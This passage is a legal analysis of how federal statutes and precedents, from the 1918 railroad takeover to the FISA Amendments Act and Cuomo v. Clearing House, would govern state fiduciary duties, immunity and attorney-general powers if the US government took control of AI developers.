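North Dakota argued that courts should presume that Congress had left state regulation in place unless it clearly said otherwise, and a group representing 37 states filed a brief. In *Northern Pacific Railway Company v. State of North Dakota* (1919), the Supreme Court ruled for the government. Chief Justice Edward White noted that section 10 expressly let the president initiate rates. He also rejected the presumption, because Congress had used its war power to put the railroads under complete federal control. White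 thought it made no sense to interpret a statute that made a fundamental change by assuming that nothing had changed.

In earlier cases, the Court had presumed that state law applied even to corporations chartered by Congress. White replied that those cases did not concern property the government had taken over to perform its own functions. This distinction may matter for AI, since the presumption against preemption became much more prominent after *Rice* in 1947. The government could rely on *Northern Pacific* if a statute had officials take possession of a developer's models and run them. Its argument would be weaker if officials only sent orders to a private board, because the government would not have replaced the company's management.

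A harder case the same day involved the telephone companies. A congressional resolution of July 1918 let the president take over telephone and telegraph systems, and he gave them to the Postmaster General to run. The resolution did not mention rates, but it included a saving clause for "lawful police regulations" copied almost word for word from the railroad act, again with an exception for stocks and bonds.

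South Dakota argued that regulating telephone rates was part of its police power. Its best evidence was that Congress had made an exception to "police regulations" for the issue of stocks and bonds. The state reasoned that Congress would hardly have needed this exception if the phrase covered only rules about health, safety and morals, so it must have had a wider meaning. This is a decent textual argument, and the state's highest court had accepted it.

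White rejected it in *Dakota Central Telephone Company v. State of South Dakota* (1919). He thought the exception was meant to protect federal control of the companies' finances, and that the state had misread a limit on its power as a broad grant of power. A state could set the prices that the United States charged for its own services only if Congress had clearly said so or strongly implied it. Justice Louis Brandeis, who had agreed with the result in the railroad case, dissented without giving reasons. The Court applied the same ruling to a suit by Kansas in *Kansas v. Burleson*.

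Copying the 1918 saving clause into a control statute would therefore preserve less state law than its words might suggest. The clause would probably cover a fire code at a data center. But directors' fiduciary duties and the attorney general's supervision of charities do not fit well under "health, safety and morals," so a drafter who wanted to be sure of keeping them would have to name them. Leaving them out would not displace them automatically, but state officials would have no express provision to rely on and would have to argue case by case about whether they conflict with federal law.

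### Who paid for the government's mistakes

A man named Ault worked for the Missouri Pacific Railroad for $2.50 a day until he was discharged in July 1918, when the railroad owed him $50. Arkansas law gave railroads seven days to pay a discharged worker, after which his daily wages continued as a penalty until they paid. Ault won a judgment against both the company and the Director General for $50 in wages and a $390 penalty.

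The Supreme Court threw out the judgment against the company in *Missouri Pacific Railroad Company v. Ault* (1921). Under Section 10, "carriers" under federal control remained liable, and Ault took this to include the corporation. Brandeis, writing for the Court, held that the word meant the transportation system, which the law could hold responsible for its own wrongs, as admiralty law does a ship. The government was liable because it was operating the system. Brandeis wrote that making the companies pay for decisions they had no power over would "at least approach the verge of constitutional power," and that Congress had not clearly required it.

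McAdoo had already ordered people to bring such suits against the Director General by name. The Director General did not contest the $50 but objected to the penalty of extra wages, and he won on that too. Brandeis reasoned that Congress had agreed to compensate people whom the railroads injured, but not to let a state punish the United States. Arkansas's courts had described the extra wages as partly compensation. Brandeis held that how to classify them was a question of federal law, and that they were clearly more punishment than compensation.

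On the day it decided *Ault*, the U.S. Supreme Court also applied the ruling to a North Carolina penalty for late delivery, in *Norfolk-Southern Railroad Company v. Owens* (1921). In *North Carolina Railroad v. Lee* (1922), the Court added that the government had operated the railroads under a power resembling eminent domain rather than as a tenant, and that only the Director General was liable.

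The rule helps directors whose company the government has taken over. If a federal official runs an AI developer and deploys a dangerous model, *Ault* suggests that a court should not hold the displaced board responsible, even if Congress did not say so. But the reasoning depends on the owners having lost control. Directors who remain in charge and carry out a federal order are still making the company's decisions, at least formally, so they need some other protection.

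### Two kinds of compliance immunity

Congress has often provided *compliance immunity*, a rule that people are not liable for what they did to obey a federal order. Two versions are still in force.

The older protection for obeying orders began with banks and other holders of foreign property. Under the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, the government could order a bank to hand over an enemy's deposit, and the depositor might later sue the bank for the money. Section 7(e) barred liability for anything done to carry out the president's orders under the act. In 1941 Congress added a version that required good faith, and in 1977 it carried that version over to the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the basis of most American economic sanctions, where it is now 50 U.S.C. 1702(a)(3). Another sentence there makes compliance a "full acquittance and discharge" of the obligation,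 so a bank that pays the government as instructed no longer owes its depositor.

The other version is section 707 of the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, early in the Korean War. It is now section 4557 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code. A factory told to fill military orders first may have to break its contracts with other customers, and section 707 protects it if those customers sue.

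The operative words differ considerably:

| | IEEPA, section 1702(a)(3) | Defense Production Act, section 707 |
|---|---|---|
| What the person followed | The statute, or a "regulation, instruction, or direction" under it | A "rule, regulation, or order" under the statute |
| State of mind | "in good faith" and "in reliance on" it | No requirement |
| Link to the harm | Anything "done or omitted" | An act or omission "resulting directly or indirectly from compliance" |
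| Liability barred | Being "held liable in any court" | "damages or penalties" |
| Order later found invalid | Not mentioned | Expressly covered |

The good-faith condition would limit how much the IEEPA wording helps directors, because Delaware plaintiffs usually have to show bad faith or disloyalty to recover money from them anyway. A shareholder who could show that directors had complied to gain personal favors from officials could use the same evidence to defeat the immunity, while directors who acted honestly would often win without it. Section 707 has no good-faith condition, so it would protect even a director with poor motives, as long as the harm resulted from obeying the order.

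Section 707 is also safer to rely on than the IEEPA clause when an order's legality is in doubt. The IEEPA clause probably protects someone who relies in good faith on an order that turns out to be invalid, but the Defense Production Act leaves no doubt that such a person is protected.

Section 707 originally protected a person from liability resulting from "his compliance" with an order. Congress broadened it further in 1952 by deleting "his." Under the current text, a manufacturer can claim protection when its parts arrive late because its supplier obeyed an order. A parent company's directors could make the same argument about an order to a subsidiary, as could SpaceX's board if officials gave an order to xAI.

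Most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it. The termination section in *Title 50* of the U.S. Code exempts section 707, so people who obeyed an order would keep their protection even if the rest of the act lapsed.

### When a request counts as an order

Officials often prefer to ask a company to cooperate before ordering it to. The Fifth Circuit's *Eastern Air Lines, Inc. v. McDonnell Douglas Corporation* (1976) is the leading case on whether section 707 covers a company that agrees. Eastern had contracted for nearly 100 jets, and 90 of them arrived late, by a total of 7,426 days. McDonnell Douglas said the Vietnam War had caused most of the delays.

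Civil and military aircraft had the same priority rating at the time. When military demand surged, the Defense Department asked to have the civilian rating removed, which would have made it harder for the industry to get materials. Manufacturers and airlines objected, and the department settled for an informal arrangement in which civil aircraft kept their rating but companies would fill particular military orders first when asked. Officials told individual firms that the government would issue a formal directive if they refused. An executive at Douglas's sole engine supplier testified that the supplier complied to stop the government from removing the civilian rating.

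The trial judge told the jury that only formal ratings and directives could excuse a delay, and Eastern won about $24.6 million. The appeals court reversed, noting that courts had read "order" in the First World War procurement laws to include informal requests if the company had no real choice. Congress had used similar language in 1950 after hearing the commerce secretary testify that the government would try voluntary methods first, with its mandatory powers as a "big stick." The judges also worried that if only formal orders counted, a supplier that cooperated would be liable while one that waited for a written order would be safe.

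Douglas, the manufacturer, still had to prove that the government's policy caused each delay. Eastern blamed bad management at Douglas, and the appeals court sent the case back for a new trial. A board that invoked section 707 after an AI accident would also have to prove that the government's order caused the failure. An order to deploy a model quickly does not explain a failure to apply a safeguard that the order allowed.

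Lawsuits against the meatpacker Tyson Foods during the COVID-19 pandemic tested how far informal government pressure can protect a company. Workers and bereaved families in Iowa and Texas sued in state court, alleging that Tyson had failed to protect employees at its plants. Tyson tried to move the cases to federal court under a statute for defendants "acting under" a federal officer. It cited federal statements that food production was critical infrastructure, and an executive order of April 28, 2020, in which President Trump invoked the Defense Production Act to keep meat plants running.

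The Eighth Circuit in *Buljic v. Tyson Foods* (2021) and the Fifth Circuit in *Glenn v. Tyson Foods* (2022) sent the cases back to the state courts. The judges concluded that the government had encouraged Tyson to stay open but had not directed it to. The executive order had given powers to the agriculture secretary, who never used them to order Tyson to do anything. Much of the conduct in *Buljic*, the Iowa case, also came before the order.

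These rulings decided which court would hear the cases, so they do not define an "order" under section 707, but they show how judges are likely to view general encouragement. They are easy to reconcile with *Eastern*, because the aircraft suppliers had received requests about particular military work from officials who could compel it and said they would, while Tyson had received the same exhortations as the rest of its industry. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein 2026) analyzes the defense secretary's threat to use the act against Anthropic in February 2026. A board that gave in to a specific threat like that one, and ideally had it in writing, would have a better claim to immunity than a board that joined a voluntary testing program.

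### Protection against whom?

Section 707 bars liability for "any act or failure to act," which seems broad enough to cover a shareholder's suit, but the federal government has argued for a much narrower reading.

The dispute arose over Agent Orange, a herbicide that American forces sprayed in Vietnam and that was contaminated with toxic dioxin. The military gave the manufacturers the formula. One of them, Thompson, at first declined to bid, according to the Federal Circuit opinion published by Justia, and the government then used the Defense Production Act to make it supply the chemical. Veterans sued the manufacturers, who settled in 1984 for $180 million. Thompson and another manufacturer, Hercules, asked the government to reimburse their shares of the settlement and their legal costs.

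The contractors lost in *Hercules v. United States* (1996). The U.S. Supreme Court found no promise by the government to cover such claims, and held that section 707 provides "immunity, not indemnity." A contractor can use section 707 as a defense when sued, but if it settles or loses, it cannot recover the money from the government. That seems harsh on Thompson, which had not wanted the job.

In its brief, the Justice Department also argued that section 707 protects contractors only from customers whose orders the government had delayed. On that view, the section would not have protected Thompson from injured veterans and would not protect directors from shareholders. The Court did not need to decide the point.

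The government's narrow reading has some support. The Fifth Circuit said in *Eastern* that, except for covering invalid orders, section 707 restates the common-law defense of impossibility, which excuses people from contracts they cannot perform. A director's fiduciary duties are not contracts of that kind. But the sentence that grants immunity mentions neither customers nor contracts, and a court could well read its phrase "any act" literally. No reported decision appears to have applied section 707 to a shareholder suit against directors, so a board that relied on it as a defense to such a suit would be taking a risk.

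### What "damages or penalties" leaves open

Even on the broad reading, section 707 covers only "damages or penalties." Shareholders might instead seek an injunction to stop the board from continuing to carry out an order, or a declaration that the directors had breached their duties. Section 707 would not bar either remedy, because neither takes money from anyone. If the order was valid, though, the Supremacy Clause would prevent a state court from forbidding compliance with it.

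The section's immunity from damages also does not prevent demands for records. Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law lets a shareholder with a proper purpose inspect certain corporate books, often as a first step towards a lawsuit. After a forced deployment, shareholders would want the minutes and any letters from officials, partly to find out whether the government had ordered the deployment or the directors had volunteered. Secrecy rules might keep some of these documents from them.

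State attorneys general could similarly subpoena a charity's files or ask a court to remove its directors without seeking damages or a penalty. A demand that directors restore diverted assets to the charity is harder to classify. *Ault* indicates that federal law would decide whether such a payment was a penalty, but Brandeis was distinguishing wages from punishment, and restoring a charity's property is not quite like either.

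The IEEPA phrase "held liable in any court" may be broader, since it is not limited to payments. But lawyers usually use "liability" to refer to past conduct, and a judge might not think that an injunction about future conduct holds anyone liable. A request for records would fit the phrase even less.

### Orders without legal authority

In April 1952, during the Korean War, a steel strike was about to begin, and President Truman ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take over most of the country's steel mills. Truman did not rely on the Defense Production Act or any other statute that authorized the seizure. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against him because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him the power.

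An order of that kind does not displace state law by itself. The 1919 telephone case came out differently because Congress had granted the power. White therefore refused to examine whether conditions justified the takeover or what had motivated it, treating these as complaints about how the president used his discretion. In the railroad case, he accepted that courts could restrain officials who exceeded their statutory authority.

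Immunity can still protect people who obeyed an invalid order, within limits. Section 707 applies to orders "issued pursuant to" the Defense Production Act. If an official invoked the act to make an AI company deploy a model and a court later found that the act did not authorize the order, the directors could use section 707 as a defense against a claim for damages over what they had already done. They would not have that defense if the president had cited only inherent powers, as Truman did. In either case, Delaware law would have applied all along, and after the ruling a shareholder could ask for an injunction to stop the deployment.

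## 1975 to 1997: the courts leave directors' duties to the states unless Congress says otherwise

Neither the railroad act of 1918 nor the Defense Production Act mentions the duties that directors owe to their company. Many federal statutes leave the same gap, and between 1975 and 1997 the Supreme Court repeatedly filled it with state law, even when a shareholder was suing under a federal statute or the company had a federal charter.

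### Political advertisements and a disputed merger

In late summer 1972, Bethlehem Steel, a Delaware corporation, used its general funds to run advertisements in *Time*, *Newsweek* and other publications quoting its chairman, Stewart Cort. A political candidate had called for a tax system that made big business pay its fair share, and Cort called the claim that large corporations weren't doing so "baloney". Ash, who owned 50 shares, believed the advertisements broke a federal criminal law against corporate spending on presidential elections. He sued the directors on the company's behalf under both that law and Delaware law.

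The trial judge ordered Ash to post $35,000 as security for legal expenses before pursuing the Delaware claim, so he dropped it. In *Cort v. Ash* (1975), the Court unanimously rejected his federal claim for damages. The statute provided for fines and imprisonment but not for suits by shareholders. Congress had passed it mainly to keep corporate money out of elections, and protecting shareholders was at best a secondary aim. Justice William Brennan wrote that investors entrust their money to directors on the understanding that state law governs the company's internal affairs, except where federal law "expressly requires" certain responsibilities toward stockholders.

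A control statute might similarly punish directors who disobeyed an order. Under *Cort*, that penalty alone would probably not let shareholders sue in federal court. They could still argue under Delaware law that the directors had breached their duties by having the company break federal law.

The next case concerned section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which, with the rule issued under it, forbids deception and manipulation in securities transactions. Delaware law lets a parent company that owns at least 90 percent of a subsidiary merge with it and buy out the other shareholders for cash, without their consent or advance notice. Santa Fe Industries, which owned 95 percent of a company called Kirby, used this procedure and offered $150 a share. Some minority shareholders thought their stock was worth at least $772 a share. They could have asked a Delaware court to appraise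 it, but they sued under section 10(b) instead, calling the low valuation a fraud.

The minority shareholders lost in *Santa Fe Industries, Inc. v. Green* (1977) because Santa Fe had given them the relevant information and deceived nobody. The Court was also reluctant to "federalize" a substantial part of corporate law without a clear indication that Congress wanted it to. Any unfair treatment of the minority by the majority shareholder was a matter for Delaware law.

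### The Burks test

In *Burks v. Lasker* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court assumed that the shareholders had a federal claim and considered whether state or federal law defined the directors' powers over the lawsuit.

Fundamental Investors, a mutual fund, bought $20 million of short-term debt from the Penn Central railroad in 1969, the year before the railroad filed for reorganization. Shareholders sued several of the fund's directors and its investment adviser under the Investment Company Act of 1940 and a companion statute. Five directors who were not defendants and had no ties to the adviser decided that the suit was not in the fund's interest and asked the judge to dismiss it. The judge did, but an appeals court reversed, holding that the 1940 act did not let directors end a serious suit against their colleagues.

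The act did not address the point. Brennan, writing for the Court, set out a two-step test. A judge first finds out what state law allows, then applies the state rule unless it is inconsistent with the policy behind the federal statute or permits something the statute prohibits.

Brennan saw no such inconsistency in letting independent directors end some suits, since Congress had relied on those same directors to be the funds' "watchdogs." When Congress wanted to stop boards from ending one kind of suit, over advisers' fees, it "said so expressly." Since neither lower court had worked out what the state rule was, he sent the case back. Justice Potter Stewart thought there was no danger of a conflict with federal policy. Justice Harry Blackmun disagreed and wrote separately that federal policy should prevail if a conflict arose.

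The Court applied the test again in *Kamen v. Kemper Financial Services, Inc.* (1991), to the requirement that a derivative plaintiff first ask the board to sue. Kamen owned shares in a mutual fund chartered in Maryland. She alleged that the fund's adviser had used a misleading proxy statement, which the 1940 act forbids, to win shareholders' approval of its contract. She had not asked the board to sue. Maryland law excused shareholders from asking when it would be futile, but the Seventh Circuit thought this exception mostly produced wasteful litigation, so it created a federal rule requiring shareholders to ask every time.

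The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Justice Thurgood Marshall reasoned that the requirement determines whether the board or a shareholder controls the company's lawsuit, and that states decide how to divide power within a corporation. On remand, Kamen argued among other things that federal policy excused her from asking. The judges immediately rejected that argument in *Kamen v. Kemper Financial Services Inc* (1991), because state law now governed the question.

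If Congress let shareholders sue on their company's behalf under a control statute without mentioning this requirement, Anthropic's shareholders would have to satisfy Delaware's version of it. SpaceX's shareholders might also have to meet the company's 3 percent ownership threshold under Texas law. They could argue under the second step of the *Burks* test that a threshold almost nobody can meet could make the federal right to sue worthless.

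### A state law that slowed takeovers

In *Burks* and *Kamen*, judges borrowed state rules to decide federal claims. In *CTS Corp. v. Dynamics Corp. of America* (1987), state law applied directly, and the Court had to decide whether a federal statute displaced it.

The Williams Act of 1968 regulates tender offers, which are public offers to buy a company's stock from its shareholders. Federal rules under the act require an offer to stay open for at least 20 business days. Indiana passed a law that applied when a buyer's stake in certain Indiana companies reached 20, 33⅓ or 50 percent. The buyer could vote the new shares only if the other shareholders approved, and could require a shareholder meeting on the question within 50 days. Six days after the law took effect, Dynamics, which owned 9.6 percent of CTS, made an offer that would have raised its stake to 27.5 percent.

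Dynamics argued that no rational buyer would pay for shares before knowing whether they carried votes, so Indiana had in effect extended the federal minimum to 50 days. The Securities and Exchange Commission sided with Dynamics. The Court upheld Indiana's law, noting that a buyer could comply with both laws by making its offer conditional on getting the votes. Justice Lewis Powell added that many ordinary state rules slow a change of control, including those that let directors serve staggered terms. He wrote that if Congress had meant to displace them all, "it would have said so explicitly."

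As a shareholder, the federal government could run into the same problem. If the Treasury bought a large stake in a company governed by a law like Indiana's, and Congress had not dealt with voting rights, the Treasury might have to ask the other shareholders for permission to vote its shares.

### A federal receiver bound by state law

The Supreme Court's decision in *O'Melveny & Myers v. FDIC* (1994) suggests that state law matters no less after federal officials have taken over a company.

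Ranbir Sahni and Lester Day owned all the stock of American Diversified Savings Bank, a California institution, and falsified its accounts. In 1985 the law firm O'Melveny & Myers worked for the bank on two real estate offerings. Federal regulators found the bank insolvent in February 1986 and took it over. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), as receiver, had the bank refund the investors and later sued the law firm for negligence. The firm replied that the bank's officers had known about the fraud, that the law treated their knowledge as the bank's, and that the receiver had inherited the bank's position. The FDIC wanted a federal rule to block this defense regardless of California law.

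Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for a unanimous Court, refused to create a federal rule. Since *Erie Railroad v. Tompkins* (1938), federal judges have had no general power to make common law. They may create a federal rule only in "few and restricted" cases, and only if state law significantly conflicts with a federal policy or interest. The closest the FDIC came to identifying such a conflict was arguing that the deposit insurance fund might lose money. Scalia answered that "there is no federal policy that the fund should always win." He also thought legislators should decide how strict lawyers' liability should be, because stricter liability might encourage careful work but also make legal services more expensive.

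Scalia drew support from a 1989 banking statute, although he was not sure that it applied to a receivership dating from 1986. The statute's succession clause gave the receiver the failed bank's rights and powers, and Scalia read this to mean that a defense valid against the bank was also valid against the FDIC. Congress had written some exceptions into the statute, such as a longer deadline for suing, and he did not think judges should add others.

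A conservator who took over OpenAI under a similar clause might sue an outside firm for failing to notice a safety problem that executives had concealed. If state law treated the executives' knowledge as the company's, the claim could fail. Congress could prevent this by writing an exception into the control statute, as it did for other defenses in 1989.

### Atherton and the federal floor

City Federal Savings Bank went into receivership in 1989, and its federal receiver sued several directors and officers over bad loans, alleging gross negligence, ordinary negligence and breaches of fiduciary duty. The defendants relied on section 1821(k), another part of the 1989 statute. Under that section, directors and officers of an insured bank "may be held personally liable" for gross negligence or worse when the government sues as conservator or receiver. The defendants argued that by authorizing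 these suits, Congress had ruled out suits for ordinary negligence.

City Federal had a federal charter, so in *Atherton v. Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation* (1997) the Court first considered whether federal common law set its directors' duties. An 1891 decision had applied a federal standard, but Justice Stephen Breyer held that it had not survived *Erie*. The FDIC, which had replaced the original receiver, argued that federally chartered banks needed a uniform rule. Breyer replied that about half of insured banks had state charters, and a uniform rule for federal banks would increase the differences between the two groups. He added that banking had thrived under very different state standards. Iowa held bank directors liable for ordinary negligence, while Indiana required recklessness or willful misconduct.

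Another argument was that, under the internal affairs doctrine, federal law should govern the directors of a federally chartered company, just as Delaware law governs the directors of a Delaware one. Breyer replied that the doctrine calls for a single source of law, which need not be federal. He suggested, without deciding, that courts might use the law of the state where a federal bank has its main office. If Congress converted Anthropic to a federal charter without specifying its directors' duties, a court might well apply the law of California, where the company has its headquarters.

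Breyer then held that section 1821(k) sets a floor. The federal gross negligence standard replaces more lenient state standards but leaves stricter ones in force. He relied first on a saving clause, which preserves "any right of the Corporation under other applicable law" (the Corporation is the FDIC). The history also supported this reading. Savings banks had been failing, the government was paying their depositors, and states including Florida and Ohio had recently made it harder to hold directors liable. Congress wanted to recover money from negligent directors, and a uniform gross negligence rule would have taken away the government's stronger claims in states with stricter standards.

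One senator had supported the provision as a way to attract qualified bank directors, which suggests he expected it to protect them. Breyer gave more weight to a Senate report confirming that the FDIC could still sue for ordinary negligence where state law allowed it. Three justices agreed with the result but thought the text was clear enough without this legislative history.

### One decision under two standards

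Suppose an AI company's board approves the release of a model after a half-hour briefing. The directors ask sensible questions but do not ask for the full test report, which a careful director would have read. The report describes a serious flaw that later costs the company $500 million.

Under an ordinary negligence rule, a court could hold the directors liable because they took less care than a reasonable director would have. Under a gross negligence rule they would probably escape, since they made a real effort to inform themselves. If Congress enacted a gross negligence provision for AI companies and a federal conservator sued this board, the outcome would depend on whether the provision was a floor or a replacement for state law:

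| State standard | Directors liable under a federal floor? | Directors liable under a federal replacement? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | Yes | No |
| Gross negligence | No | No |
| Recklessness | No | No |

If the board had instead approved the release without any briefing or discussion, a court might well find gross negligence. The conservator could then win under either kind of provision, even in a state that normally required recklessness.

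Because the federal standard is only a floor, directors keep their state-law defenses against claims that depend on state law. *The Duty of Care of Bank Directors and Officers* (Moll and Hill, 2017) explains that the FDIC sued many directors of failed banks after the 2008 financial crisis, and that *Atherton* let it use either the federal standard or a stricter state one. In Maryland, the FDIC sued over seven commercial loans that had cost a bank more than $7 million, but state law prevented it from suing for ordinary negligence, as the law firm BCLP describes in *Maryland's business judgment rule bars FDIC's ordinary negligence claims*.

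Section 1821(k) would be a poor model for a drafter who wanted to protect directors. When the government sued, a federal floor like this one would probably override the exemption from duty-of-care damages in most large Delaware companies' charters. The section also leaves the definition of gross negligence to state law, so the floor can vary by state. Its saving clause mentions only the FDIC's rights, so a control statute that copied it would clearly preserve a conservator's claims, but shareholders would have to rely on the general presumption that state law survives.

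### A statute that is silent or adds a duty

If a control statute required boards to carry out federal orders but did not mention state law, directors' duties under Delaware law would remain in force except where they conflicted with an order. As under the 1918 railroad act, shareholders could probably still sue over decisions that the orders left to the directors.

If Congress added a federal duty, such as protecting models from foreign spies, directors would owe it in addition to their existing duties under Delaware law. If they hired a security firm that one of them owned, at an inflated price, shareholders would still have an ordinary claim for disloyalty. To remove the Delaware duties, Congress would have to make the federal duty exclusive or expressly displace the state ones.

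### Would a security statute displace more?

Government lawyers could object that these cases involved mutual funds, mergers and failed banks, and that courts should be readier to infer that a statute about war or national security displaces state law. *Northern Pacific* supports this argument, since the Court refused in 1919 to presume that state rate regulation survived a wartime takeover.

The later opinions also leave room for the argument. Scalia noted in *O'Melveny* that the state rules at issue did not govern the conduct of the United States or "its agents or contractors." In *Atherton*, Breyer listed subjects on which the Court had created federal common law, including foreign relations, the armed forces and government contractors. He also stressed that the FDIC was acting only as a receiver, not pursuing the government's own interest as an insurer. If the government directed an AI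 company's work for a war, it would be pursuing its own interests.

The government's best precedent from this period is probably *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A Marine helicopter copilot drowned after a crash, and his father sued the manufacturer under Virginia law over the design of the escape hatch. Although Congress had passed no statute protecting the manufacturer, the Court held that state law cannot make a military contractor liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of dangers that only the contractor knew about. By analogy, directors who gave officials their staff's test results and then deployed a model exactly as officials specified would have a good argument against paying damages for that decision. A federal appeals court partly supported this argument in 2014,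 when it refused to apply Delaware fiduciary duties to the New York Federal Reserve Bank's rescue of the insurer AIG.

But *Boyle* protects a contractor only for choices the government actually made, so, like section 707, it would not cover safeguards an order left to the board. *Boyle* also concerned an injury to an outsider, while in *Kamen* Marshall wrote that the presumption in favor of state law is "particularly strong" where private parties expected state law to govern their relationship, including in corporate law. An emergency does not necessarily change this. Congress passed the 1989 banking statute during a costly financial crisis, and the Court still left stricter state duties in place.

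A security purpose would therefore help directors most if a shareholder sought damages from them for obeying a valid order. It would help much less if they had profited personally from the arrangement.

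## 2006 to 2018: blocking state attorneys general without commanding the states

Most of the plaintiffs from *Cort* to *Atherton* were shareholders or federal receivers, but state officials can also demand a company's records, fine it or sue it. In 2008 Congress took some of those powers from them to protect telephone companies accused of helping with federal surveillance. Anyone drafting a control statute to keep state attorneys general out of an AI developer's affairs would probably start from that law, although a 2018 Supreme Court decision made its wording risky to copy.

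### Five states question the telephone companies

In December 2005, the *New York Times* reported that President George W. Bush had ordered the National Security Agency (NSA) to eavesdrop on some communications without warrants, and that telephone companies were helping. Customers sued the companies. According to EFF, a digital-rights group, New Jersey's attorney general and the utility regulators of Maine, Connecticut, Vermont and Missouri began asking questions.

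Some asked for a great deal, as the federal district court in San Francisco later recounted in *In re National Security Agency Telecommunications Records Litigation* (2009). New Jersey's attorney general wanted every order, subpoena and warrant that federal officials had given Verizon for call records. Missouri's regulators wanted to know how many customers' records AT&T had handed over. Maine's regulators wanted Verizon only to swear to the truth of what it had already told them, including that it had not given customer records to the NSA.

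The United States sued to stop all five inquiries. In February 2007 a federal judge in Maine temporarily blocked a contempt hearing against Verizon, ruling that national security outweighed the state's interest in a quick answer, the Sun Journal reported. The cases then went to Judge Vaughn Walker in San Francisco. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, he held in July 2007 that no federal statute preempted the inquiries, and that they did not violate the federal government's immunity from state regulation or intrude on its power over foreign affairs. He left open whether the government could still win by invoking its privilege to keep state secrets out of court.

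The 2007 ruling came from a single trial judge, but it shows the weakness of relying on a national-security purpose without a statute that displaces state law.

### The immunity from private suits

Congress passed the FISA Amendments Act in July 2008, while the litigation was still going on. (FISA is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978.) One section, now 50 U.S.C. 1885a, requires courts to dismiss a civil suit against a person "for providing assistance to an element of the intelligence community" if the US attorney general certifies that one of five conditions applies:

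- The secret court that oversees foreign-intelligence surveillance ordered the assistance.
- An official certified the request in writing under one of two older surveillance laws.
- The government issued a directive under certain other surveillance provisions.
- The assistance was part of the president's program after September 11, 2001, and officials told the company in writing that the president had authorized it and that it was lawful.
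- The company did not provide the assistance at all.

A judge checks only whether "substantial evidence" supports the certification, and may read classified evidence without showing it to the plaintiffs. If the US attorney general says disclosure would harm national security, the judge may not reveal which condition applied, so the public cannot tell from a dismissal whether the company helped.

This immunity is broader than section 707 of the Defense Production Act, which bars only "damages or penalties." Section 1885a ends the whole civil suit, so it also stops a plaintiff who wants an injunction or a declaration. But companies cannot invoke it themselves, as Walker pointed out in a companion order on the private suits, and the attorney general might refuse to certify anything for a developer that had quarrelled with the administration. Directors would also want Congress to name them, since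 the definitions cover a provider's officers, employees and agents but do not mention directors.

Attorney General Michael Mukasey certified that the telephone companies qualified, and Walker dismissed the customers' claims in June 2009. The Ninth Circuit largely affirmed in December 2011, in an opinion covering 33 lawsuits (available on FindLaw).

The customers argued that Congress had let the attorney general repeal surveillance law case by case. They compared this power to the line-item veto, which had let presidents cancel parts of spending laws until the Supreme Court struck it down. Judge Margaret McKeown replied that a certification leaves the law as Congress wrote it and triggers a defense that Congress created. Federal officials already had comparable powers, such as granting immunity to witnesses they compel to testify.

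The customers also objected that Congress had given the attorney general no standard for deciding whether to certify. McKeown thought the five conditions gave enough guidance, especially in national security, where courts let Congress delegate more freely. Such objections are still hard to win. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a broad delegation over telephone subsidies by six votes to three.

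The customers' due process complaint was more serious, because they could not see the evidence against them. The court answered that they knew the five possible grounds, could dispute each one, and had submitted hundreds of pages of public material. A judge had also reviewed the secret evidence.

McKeown also relied on Congress having left customers free to sue the government. Some of them did sue the NSA, and eventually lost. A law that closed every court to a constitutional claim would raise what the Supreme Court has called a "serious constitutional question." A shareholder's claim that directors breached their duties arises under state law, so Congress could probably end it without providing a substitute. But a claim that the government had taken the shareholders' property arises under the Constitution, and a control statute would be safer if it did not block it.

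### The bar on state investigations

Under the other section, now 50 U.S.C. § 1885b, "No State shall have authority to" investigate a communications provider's alleged assistance to an intelligence agency, require anyone to disclose information about it, impose an administrative sanction for it, or sue to enforce a demand for disclosure. The United States may sue to enforce the ban, which also applied to inquiries already under way. The Senate Intelligence Committee explained that states have an important role in regulating these companies but should stay out of the companies' relationship with intelligence agencies.

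Section 1885b is still in force, and it might already protect some AI developers. The 2008 definition of a provider includes companies that offer computer processing or storage to the public, and OpenAI or Anthropic could argue that this describes them. But the section would protect them only for helping an intelligence agency such as the NSA. Work for the rest of the Defense Department would not count, nor would a deployment ordered by the Commerce Department.

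The list would also suit a charity poorly, because it does not mention suits to remove a charity's directors or recover its assets. Congress relied on section 1885a to stop suits over the assistance itself, so a state attorney general could bring such a suit if the US attorney general did not certify.

The five states argued that section 1885b violated the Tenth Amendment. They conceded that it did not require their officials to do anything, but said it stopped the states from protecting their citizens and made it unclear which government was responsible. They also complained that it was vague and lacked the judicial review Congress had built into the private immunity. Vermont said it had already dropped its questions about the NSA, and the states asked Walker to go through the remaining questions one by one.

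Walker ruled against the state officials on the same day he ruled against the customers. In his view, section 1885b did not commandeer state officials because it only prohibited actions rather than requiring them, and Congress had particularly strong authority over national security. He blocked even the harmless questions because every inquiry had started as an attempt to find out about the NSA. A state could ask the same questions later in an investigation with a different purpose.

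None of the states appealed, so the Ninth Circuit never considered section 1885b. A government lawyer using this episode against a state attorney general could cite only Walker's decision, and its main argument is weaker now than when he wrote it.

### Supervising a company and suing it

Less than four weeks after Walker's orders, the Supreme Court ruled on an older method of keeping state officials away from companies. The National Bank Act of 1864 provides that no national bank "shall be subject to any visitorial powers" except those that federal law authorizes or that are "vested in the courts of justice." *Visitation* is a sovereign's power to supervise a corporation, including by inspecting its books at will.

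In 2005, New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sent several national banks letters "in lieu of subpoena" asking for unpublished information about their lending, to see whether they had broken the state's fair-lending laws. The federal bank regulator and a trade group sued. A federal regulation treated a state's lawsuit against a bank as a form of visitation, so it barred Spitzer from suing the banks as well as from demanding their records.

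The Court held by five votes to four in *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association* (2009) that New York could sue the banks to enforce its laws. But its attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, who had succeeded Spitzer, could not issue a subpoena on his own authority, because that was visitation. Justice Scalia explained that a visitor can inspect a company's records for any reason or none, while an attorney general who sues must file a proper complaint, survive a motion to dismiss and follow the court's rules on evidence. He thought it bizarre to leave a state's law in force but stop the state from enforcing it.

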